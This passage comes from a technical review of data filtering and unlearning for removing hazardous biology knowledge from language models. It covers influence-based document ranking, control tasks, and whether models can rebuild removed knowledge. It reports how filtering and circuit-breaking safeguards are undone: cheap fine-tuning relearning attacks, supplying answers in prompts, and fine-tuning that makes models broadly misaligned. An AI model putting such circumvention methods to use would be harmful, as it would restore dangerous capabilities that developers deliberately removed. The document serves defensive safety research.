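The search was also easy because relevant papers made up 85% of the mix. The task was only to find the most useful tokens in that mix, whereas in a web corpus such papers might be a tiny fraction of the text. With so few irrelevant documents, there were few chances for the errors seen in influence rankings at scale, such as grammar pages and podcast announcements near the top.

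Quirke and colleagues used plain influence, without control tasks, and their case study does not report benign performance after removal. The chosen tokens might have taught hazardous details, general biology or how to answer multiple-choice questions, and removing them would raise the loss on the biosecurity questions in all three cases. Testing on ordinary microbiology questions in the same format would have helped to distinguish these cases and to judge whether control tasks are needed. If the loss on those questions had risen by 0.060, the removal would have damaged biology or test-taking in general, with almost no specific effect on the hazard. If it had risen by only 0.005, plain influence would have selected tokens specific to the hazard without any subtraction.

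### Harmful advice and the model's own answers as controls

Fine-tuning runs are short enough to repeat many times, so fine-tuning studies can separate the effect of a filter from variation between runs. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* trained 12 models for every filter, one for each combination of four random initialisations and three data orders. The training sets contained 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. Models trained on such data also give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

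The study has a contrast built into its target. For each of 44 test questions, the researchers sampled ten answers from the misaligned model and had another model score how well aligned each one was. They subtracted the average score for that question, which left a positive weight for the better answers and a negative one for the worse answers. If $a_i$ is the weight of answer $i$, and its gradient consists of a shared part $s$ and an individual part $d_i$, then

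$$\sum_i a_i(s+d_i)=\sum_i a_i d_i$$

because the weights add up to zero. Fluent English and the habit of giving advice drop out, and nobody has to choose a control weight. In effect, the model's own good answers to the same question are the controls.

A developer could do this with hazard questions by weighting correct answers against incorrect ones. Documents with harmless supporting facts would still score high, which is also a drawback of pairs that differ only in whether the answer is correct. The study did not compare the centred weights with uncentred ones, so it also does not measure the value of the contrast.

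A model trained on the full set of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence lowered this rate to about 40%, while removing the lowest 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% made hardly any difference. The baseline ranked examples with WildGuard, a moderation classifier that uses only the text and not the trained model. Removing the examples ranked most harmful did not change the rate significantly.

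WildGuard was at a disadvantage there because all of the examples were harmful. In a mixture of equal parts good and bad advice, it ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the influence score. Yet removing the top 20% by influence left models slightly less misaligned than removing the top 20% by WildGuard. A ranking that is better at separating bad examples from good ones can therefore be less effective for choosing which examples to remove.

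The fall from 45% to 40% also shows how hard it is to remove something a model can learn from most of the data. A random 5% of the examples was enough to make a model about as misaligned as the full set did. If hazardous knowledge is as repetitive as bad advice, a developer would have to find nearly all of its sources to remove it. Specialist facts that appear in only a few papers may be easier to remove.

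The researchers also tested whether the ranking depended on the kind of question. They divided the 44 questions into three groups, covering everyday personal advice, the model's persona and worldview, and safety and harm, and computed scores from one group at a time. Each ranking still predicted which examples would raise misalignment on the other groups, and scores from the matching group predicted this only slightly better. General misbehaviour may transfer across question groups more easily than separate facts about a hazardous subject would.

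Rankings did not transfer as well between models. For the career and education data, scores from some pairs of models were negatively correlated, while scores from two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering generally worked best with scores from the model the researchers were about to train. For toxicity, by contrast, small scoring models did almost as well as large ones.

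### Replacing the loss with a concept

*Concept Influence* changes the target of the score in another way, by replacing the task loss with a measure of a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers can often find a direction $v$ in a model's activations that corresponds to the trait. The strength of the trait in a text $x$ is then the dot product $v^\top a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer. Using $-v^\top a(x)$ as the loss scores each training example by how much it strengthens the trait, whatever words the model uses to express it.

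One can compute a direction for a trait by subtracting average activations on ordinary text from average activations on text with the trait, as Coalson and colleagues did for toxicity. This makes the contrast with benign material before anyone computes an influence score. The direction could also be combined with control tasks.

The experiments used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and four fine-tuning sets. The sets contained extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or wrong solutions to school mathematics, and half of each set was benign. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those at the top, retrained the models and had a language model rate how "evil" their answers were. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the concept score did better than ordinary influence on all four sets.

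A much faster method also did well in many cases. It takes the dot product of each example's activation with the trait direction, without computing gradients. For 1,000 examples this took 57 seconds, while the concept score took about 1,170. But the faster method sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among the mathematics problems, whose mistakes look nothing like evil behaviour. Influence scores were more reliable there because they reflect how training on an example changes the model.

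The study also used real conversations to measure how much ability a model loses when its training data is filtered. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations in an open dataset raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that the fast method ranked as safest also gave a score of 67, but a rating of 0.8. The biosecurity experiment lacks this kind of paired measurement. Still, following instructions is a very general ability, and a similar test for hazardous biology would have to measure performance on benign biology. It would also need a concept direction that represents the hazardous part of the subject, since a direction for biology as a whole would do little more than a topic filter.

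### Choosing data for unlearning

Developers who discover a problem after training may prefer to change the existing model, and most unlearning methods require a forget set and a retain set to do this. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient similarity to choose both. Its method, RASLIK, computes the gradient of an unwanted output and compares its direction with the gradient of each training example, after compressing both with random projections. Examples whose gradients point the same way as the output's go into the forget set, and those whose gradients point the opposite way go into the retain set. Both sets come from the same scores, with the sign reversed for the retain set, so RASLIK doesn't need to score the examples twice.

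The RASLIK experiments used two models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions mixed with examples to be unlearned. In one dataset, those examples paired prompts beginning with "Howdy!" with science fiction, and in the other they taught knowledge about a virtual world. The experiments compared RASLIK with random selection, BM25, text-embedding similarity, and an "oracle" that used the true labels to pick both the forget set and the retain set. The unlearning algorithms raised the loss on the forget set while training on the retain set to preserve other abilities.

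The next table shows the science-fiction results for a 7-billion-parameter model and one of two algorithms. The first two numeric columns show how much the model's answers overlap with reference answers. The overlap should be low for the target and high for ordinary prompts.

| Selection method | Overlap on target | Overlap on ordinary prompts | Target answers judged free of science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
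| Random | 0.569 | 0.844 | 4% |
| Embeddings | 0.236 | 0.485 | 63% |
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.460 | 57% |
| Oracle | 0.239 | 0.418 | 87% |
| RASLIK | 0.272 | 0.555 | 91% |
| RASLIK with a random retain set | 0.290 | 0.511 | 47% |

RASLIK preserved more of the model's ordinary answers than the other targeted methods and removed the science fiction most reliably, although its overlap with the target was a little higher than the oracle's. In all eight combinations of model, dataset and algorithm, no other method did better on both forgetting and retention. That standard is easy to meet, since random selection also meets it in this table by forgetting almost nothing.

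The last row suggests that the choice of retain set matters a great deal. The contrastive score could improve that choice, because RASLIK has no control tasks, and an example whose gradient opposes the unwanted output may not teach anything the developer wants to keep. With separate control and hazard scores, the developer could choose documents with high control influence and low hazard influence, such as the ecology lecture in the five-document example (0.65 and 0.20). Nobody appears to have tried this for hazardous knowledge.

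However, unlearning results are a poor test of the forget ranking. In an experiment on a smaller model, Liu and colleagues replaced half of the oracle's forget set with random examples unrelated to the target. With the same algorithm as in the table, overlap on the target went from 0.084 to 0.079 and overlap on ordinary prompts from 0.147 to 0.149. By these measures, a ranking that was wrong half the time would have looked as good as a perfect one. Removing data before training does not compensate for such errors, because the model still learns from any document the ranking misses.

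### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that ranks hazardous documents in a pretraining corpus contrastively and tests the ranking by retraining. Coalson and colleagues used the closest method, and Quirke and colleagues studied the closest subject. The experiment would require training models on at least four filtered versions of the same corpus, each with the same number of tokens removed, and a reference model on the full corpus.

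| Documents removed | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Highest hazard influence | Shows what influence achieves without subtraction |
| Highest contrastive score | Shows what the subtraction adds |
| Highest classifier score for the hazardous subject | Shows whether influence is worth its cost |
| Random | Shows the effect of having less text |

The two influence rankings should come from the same model and estimator, and all four versions should remove text in units of the same size. Otherwise the result would have the same flaw as the toxicity study, in which several things changed at once. It would also help to test removing different fractions of the corpus, since one method might be best at removing the worst 0.1% and another at removing the worst 5%.

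Each model would answer held-out hazard questions, benign questions close to the hazard, and questions about the fundamentals of the field. If the contrastive version reduced hazardous ability as much as plain influence did and preserved more benign biology, that would be direct evidence that the subtraction helps. The contrastive version could also preserve benign biology because it removed little that the hazard depends on, in which case scores on the hazard questions would barely change. If the classifier did equally well, a developer would have no reason to compute influence scores. Testing whether a filtered model can relearn the hazardous knowledge would require training it further after these tests.

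Variation between identical runs would limit what the experiment could detect. If the loss on the hazard questions has a standard deviation of 0.02 across such runs, the difference between two averages of 12 runs has a standard error of about 0.008, so a true difference of 0.016 would be barely detectable. With a single run of each version, the standard error would be 0.028, and the same difference would be too small to detect. Twelve runs of each of the five versions would require 60 pretraining runs for each size of forget set. That is feasible for very small models, but they may not be able to answer the hazard questions even before any data is removed.

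A version that needs less compute could start, as Quirke and colleagues did, with a model pretrained on filtered text, but reverse the proportions of their mix. Hazard-proxy papers could make up 1% of the additional training data, with web pages, textbooks and benign papers making up the rest. This would test whether the rankings can separate hazardous material from the kinds of documents that tend to be mistaken for it. The developer would also know which papers came from the forget corpus, so the same runs could measure precision, recall and the effect of removal. They would still test continued training, and a model that learns the subject from the beginning of pretraining might depend on different documents.

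## Whether the general knowledge left behind can rebuild the hazard

At $\lambda = 1$, a document that helps hazard tasks and control tasks equally scores zero, however much the hazard depends on it. A page with an influence of 0.01 on both sets of tasks gets the same score as a textbook with 0.80 on both. The corpus therefore keeps fundamentals, the general knowledge of a field that benign work also needs. The objection is that a model could use them to rebuild the hazard after the developer has removed the top-ranked documents. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) makes a similar point, that measuring each document's influence on an unwanted subject relative to the text that stays is only a proxy for what the model will learn from that text.

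Removing the specialist documents is enough if a hazardous task requires both them and the fundamentals, but it achieves little if a model can work out the specialist part from the fundamentals. A developer can't distinguish these cases using influence scores, because a textbook on the fundamentals scores high in both. The score estimates how slightly more or less of the textbook would affect a model that has already trained on the specialist documents. To find out which case holds, the developer has to retrain the model without those documents.

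The hazard could come back if the model infers the missing knowledge from the documents that remain, relearns it from a small amount of new text, or receives it in the prompt.

### Inference from the remaining documents

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested how far removing relevant documents stops a model from learning a fact. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose training data and intermediate states are public. They picked facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, that a model first answered correctly at a particular point in training. Then they went back to an earlier state, replaced the documents that mentioned both Paris and France, and repeated that stretch of training.

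Accuracy on these facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either Paris or France. Those were 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% for documents that mentioned both. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

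Sindlinger and colleagues left open whether a sentence that mentions Paris without France helps teach the fact. These results suggest that such sentences do help, at least in large numbers. This is a problem for a contrastive ranking because a document that mentions only one of the two usually also helps with many ordinary questions, so subtracting its influence on benign tasks would remove most of its score.

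Exam questions often have no pair of names to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the 1,000 documents that best matched each question according to BM25. On science questions that the smaller model had just learned, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3%, against a baseline of 25%. On MMLU questions it fell only from 89.8% to 76.0%. Across three exams and both models, between 34% and 78% of the accuracy above the baseline remained. Exploratory runs with 2,000 documents per question gave nearly the same results, so the remaining accuracy did not come from the next 1,000 matches.

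Inference is only one possible explanation for the knowledge that survived. The models had already trained on earlier text, which Nadkarni and colleagues left unchanged, and each rerun covered only 150 to 500 training steps. The search may also have missed documents that state a fact in other words. The experiment shows that a developer can remove the most obviously relevant documents and still leave much of the knowledge in place. It does not show what a contrastive forget set would leave behind, because Nadkarni and colleagues chose documents by shared names and search scores.

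The grammar experiment by Misra and Mahowald (2024) is clearer evidence that models can infer what was removed, because their models learned the missing construction from related ones. But Misra and Mahowald chose the text to remove by its grammatical form, not by influence. Grammar is also relatively easy to infer, since related constructions follow similar rules. A measurement reported in a single paper cannot be inferred from general biology in the same way. Laboratory procedures may be closer to grammar, because one procedure often resembles another. Subtraction also tends to keep documents that teach a general technique, because they are the most likely to help with both hazardous and benign questions.

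*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested inference on biological sequences. A protein language model learns to predict hidden parts of a protein, much as a text model predicts words. The researchers used taxonomic labels to remove viral proteins from the training data, then trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The strictest filter also removed non-viral proteins with similar sequences, bringing the total removed to 4.8% of the data.

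Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions of other proteins almost unchanged. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, so general knowledge of proteins did not make up for the missing viral data. When the filter removed only some virus families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, its predictions worsened mostly for those families. Training on the remaining families did little to make up for the missing ones.

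Some of the capability did carry over in another test, in which the models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved on viral proteins 36% as much as the unfiltered versions did, with a confidence interval of 13% to 60%. Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions and viral measurements rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On 16 other sets of viral measurements, with no close relatives in the fine-tuning data, the same training closed 33% of the gap.

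Of these experiments, this one tests the objection most directly, because the recovery came from data that the filter allowed. The recovery was only partial, and the unfiltered model still performed better after the same fine-tuning. Taxonomic labels also separate data more cleanly than any ranking of documents could, and the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

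In text models, too, filtering has a larger effect as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a classifier to remove medical text from educational web pages. When they removed whole documents, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less compute. When they removed individual tokens instead, it did only as well as one trained with about 7,000 times less. Both factors increased with model size. But these models and the protein models have at most 3 billion parameters, and the tests mostly score single predictions. A model that can reason at length might work out more of the removed knowledge from the same fundamentals.

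O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about hazardous biology itself and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document that their keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The models scored at about chance on the WMDP biosecurity questions when they had to rate each possible answer separately. Filtering had minor side effects on general abilities.

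The keyword filter in this experiment probably removed many of the fundamentals along with the hazardous papers. In the data for the last stage of pretraining, the keywords flagged 9.36% of the documents, but a classifier labelled only about half of those hazardous. A contrastive ranking is meant to keep the other half. The experiment therefore suggests that the remaining knowledge does not rebuild the hazard when much of the neighbouring science is also removed, but this may not hold when only the hazardous papers are removed.

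O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better against knowledge than against tendencies such as toxicity. Precise facts come from a small share of the documents, while a model can be toxic without knowing any particular facts. If they are right, specialist facts are a more promising target for a forget set than the toxic language on which Coalson and colleagues tested a contrastive score. The success of filtering would also depend on how much of the hazard consists of such facts.

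### Relearning from a little new text

A model that has the fundamentals but never learned the hazardous material may learn it quickly once someone supplies the missing text. Anyone can try this with an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the WMDP forget papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. These filtered models resisted the training more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining.

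Circuit breaking, the main safeguard compared with filtering, trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it but left the filtered models' hazard scores unchanged. The articles are unlikely to have taught the specialist answers, so the models with circuit breaking must have still contained them, while the filtered models apparently did not.

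In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost, then tested them on other such facts that could not be inferred from the first ones. The models recovered much of their knowledge of those other facts, so unlearning had hidden that knowledge without removing it. The facts to be forgotten were given in advance, not chosen by a contrastive ranking. A developer could run the same test on a contrastively filtered model by fine-tuning it on half of the hazardous topics and testing it on the other half. If the model's performance on the other half recovered, either the ranking had missed documents that teach those topics or the model could infer them from the rest of what it had learned.

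Glarou and Jaggi found that filtering offered much less resistance to relearning in their experiments. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and trained models with up to about a billion parameters. A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the tokens were gone. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles until it predicted unseen articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

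Their own method adds suppression to filtering. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. This raised the tokens needed for recovery to 2.09 million, still only 0.01% of pretraining tokens. The table gives their results for the largest models. The loss columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting correct answers. RMU is the unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, applied here to the filtered model.

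| Method | Added loss, medical answers | Added loss, biology answers | Added loss, general answers | PubMed tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

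The gap between 0.10 million tokens here and 305 million in the biosecurity experiment is probably partly due to what the researchers measured. A model can get better at predicting PubMed articles by learning their style and common vocabulary, while the biosecurity questions require specific facts. After a longer round of fine-tuning, the model with suppression still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone.

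*DETER* selected documents with a classifier, and the biosecurity experiment selected them with keywords. A contrastive forget set would leave more of the neighbouring science in the corpus, so a model trained without that set would probably relearn the subject at least as fast. None of these experiments measures how much the fundamentals contribute to relearning. A developer could measure this by training two models without the hazardous text, one of them also without the textbooks, and comparing how much new text each needed to relearn the subject.

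Recovery is inexpensive for someone who already has the removed text. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model's performance on viral proteins for at most about $80 of computing time. They estimate that one fine-tuning run of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain, since Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions. But most viral protein sequences are public, and the text would also be easy to obtain if the forget set consisted mainly of readily available published papers.

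### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions from abstracts of the WMDP forget papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a nonexpert but trivial with the abstract. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, so adding circuit breaking to filtering helped. No combination of defences worked when the attacker fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

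These questions tested reading more than biology, because the abstracts contained the answers. A better test of the objection would supply one missing step and require the model to combine it with textbook knowledge. That knowledge should matter much more in such a test, since a model without it might repeat the supplied step but be unable to apply it. So a model trained on contrastively filtered data could be more useful to an attacker with the right document than one trained on keyword-filtered data, even if both did equally badly without the document. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure this, and they filtered with keywords and a classifier.

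They point out that someone who can find the passage can also read it without a model, which limits how much help the model adds. That is true of simple lookups, but less so when the model explains a passage or adapts it to a new problem. Developers who keep their models on their own servers could also use this ability by leaving specialist knowledge out of the model and supplying it from a database to trusted users only.

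### Why a developer might keep the fundamentals

Removing the fundamentals would not be worthwhile, even if the hazard depends on them. The model would become worse at medical and public-health work, and an attacker could restore the fundamentals through fine-tuning or the prompt, since they are in any university library.

The stronger part of this reply is that far more people have a legitimate use for a textbook than for a specialist paper. The argument from availability is weaker because many specialist papers are also public. If availability alone made it pointless to remove textbooks, it would often be pointless to remove the papers too.

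Rathi and Radford tried to train models that knew biology but not the neighbouring field of medicine. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens. In models with 521 million parameters, they varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50%. For the same loss on medical text, hiding tokens left the models better at biology than dropping documents did. In the 1.8-billion-parameter models, filtering reduced scores on two medical exams to about chance. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology score and had no effect on less related subjects.

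In the table, compared with document filtering, token filtering added 0.57 to the loss on biology answers and raised the PubMed text needed for recovery by only 0.13 million tokens. Suppression added 0.15 to the biology loss and raised the requirement by nearly 2 million tokens. Removing more of the text shared with a neighbouring field therefore seems an inefficient way to make relearning harder. These results cover one subject, with one pretraining run per setting, and a classifier chose the text in every case.

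A model that lacks the basics of a subject can also mislead ordinary users. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. To deal with this, they trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. After token removal, the model refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. After document filtering, it refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions.

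Rathi and Radford's results also give the reply some direct support. Their models kept most of their knowledge of biology and still scored near chance on the medical exams, so they did not rebuild medical knowledge from the neighbouring science. But the classifier had removed medicine's fundamentals along with its specialist knowledge. A contrastive ranking with benign medical questions as the control would keep the fundamentals, so the result might be different.

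### Remedies and what they cost

A developer who worries that the fundamentals could help rebuild the hazard could lower the control weight $\lambda$. A smaller $\lambda$ subtracts less shared influence of every kind, so it raises the scores of general-language documents along with those that teach the fundamentals. In the five-document example, with the original control and $\lambda = 0.5$, the grammar page scores just above the microbiology textbook, so a forget set that includes the textbook must also include the grammar page. If effects added up, removing both along with the specialist paper would eliminate 90% of the hazard influence and 71% of the control influence.

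A more distant control, such as law questions in the same format, avoids that problem because it cancels the influence of general language but little of the influence of biology. The next table uses invented values for the law questions. With this control, the textbook now scores higher than the specialist paper, and the grammar page scores far lower than both.

| Document | Hazard influence | Influence on law questions | Score with law control, λ = 1 | Shared-knowledge score |
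|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar page | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Microbiology textbook | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Specialist hazard paper | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Ecology lecture | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unrelated blog | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With a distant control, the method also removes benign biology, because the ranking becomes something close to a topic filter. A classifier could probably produce a similar list with much less computation. No experiment in this section tested a smaller $\lambda$ or a more distant control on hazardous knowledge.

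The last column shows another option, a second ranking that looks for fundamentals directly. A document ranks high if it helps with both the hazard tasks and benign biology, but not with law:

$$S(z)=\min\left[I(z,\text{hazard}),\,I(z,\text{biology})\right]-I(z,\text{law})$$

Here the influence on biology comes from the original control tasks, so the textbook gets $0.70 - 0.20 = 0.50$. Experts could search the documents on this list for passages that belong in the forget set, or estimate how much of the hazard influence the developer has chosen to keep. The developer would not have to delete the documents themselves. Computing the extra scores takes little time once the documents' gradients are available, but in a real corpus the list could contain most good biology textbooks, and reviewing it would be expensive. The proposal is also untested, and it depends on three noisy estimates instead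 of the two in an ordinary contrastive score.

Experiments support suppression during pretraining, but only with documents chosen by a classifier. Documents with high contrastive scores might work better, because they share less with benign work, so training against them should damage the fundamentals less. However, when Glarou and Jaggi suppressed only the medical tokens in each document, biology performance fell less, but the medical ability was also easier to restore by fine-tuning. A narrower choice of documents could have the same drawback.

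Hazard questions that closely resemble the removed documents are too easy a test, whichever forget set the developer chooses. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, use the term "derived capability" for an ability that a model gained from certain data and can apply beyond the examples in that data. For example, a developer might train a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission and later be told to remove their influence. The model may stop reproducing those solutions but still be better at mathematics because of them. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model on new problems that need the same skill, then checking whether it regains the ability with further training faster than a model that never saw the data learns it.

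They define unlearning as matching a model retrained without the forget set. By that standard, a hazardous capability that the remaining data can support is not a failure of unlearning, because the retrained model would have it too. The fault would lie in the choice of the forget set. A developer who wants to detect this needs another reference model, trained without the whole field. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the full model on new hazard problems, $B$ the accuracy after removing the forget set, and $C$ the accuracy after removing the field. The share of the field's contribution that survives is

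$$\frac{B-C}{A-C}$$

For example, if the three models scored 65%, 45% and 30%, 43% would survive. The third model might fail partly because it doesn't know the vocabulary, so the developer should include questions that explain their terms. The comparison takes three pretraining runs, or many more if the developer repeats them to average out random variation. It would be realistic only with models much smaller than the largest ones, and smaller models may be worse at drawing conclusions from fundamentals.

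A less expensive test needs only the full model and the filtered one. The developer fine-tunes both on benign problems from the field, with no hazardous text, and measures how much this narrows the gap between them on hazard problems. Maiwald and colleagues ran this test with non-viral proteins. For hazardous knowledge in text, it would show whether someone could rebuild the capability with material the developer deliberately left in the corpus. None of the studies in this section ran it on a contrastively filtered model.
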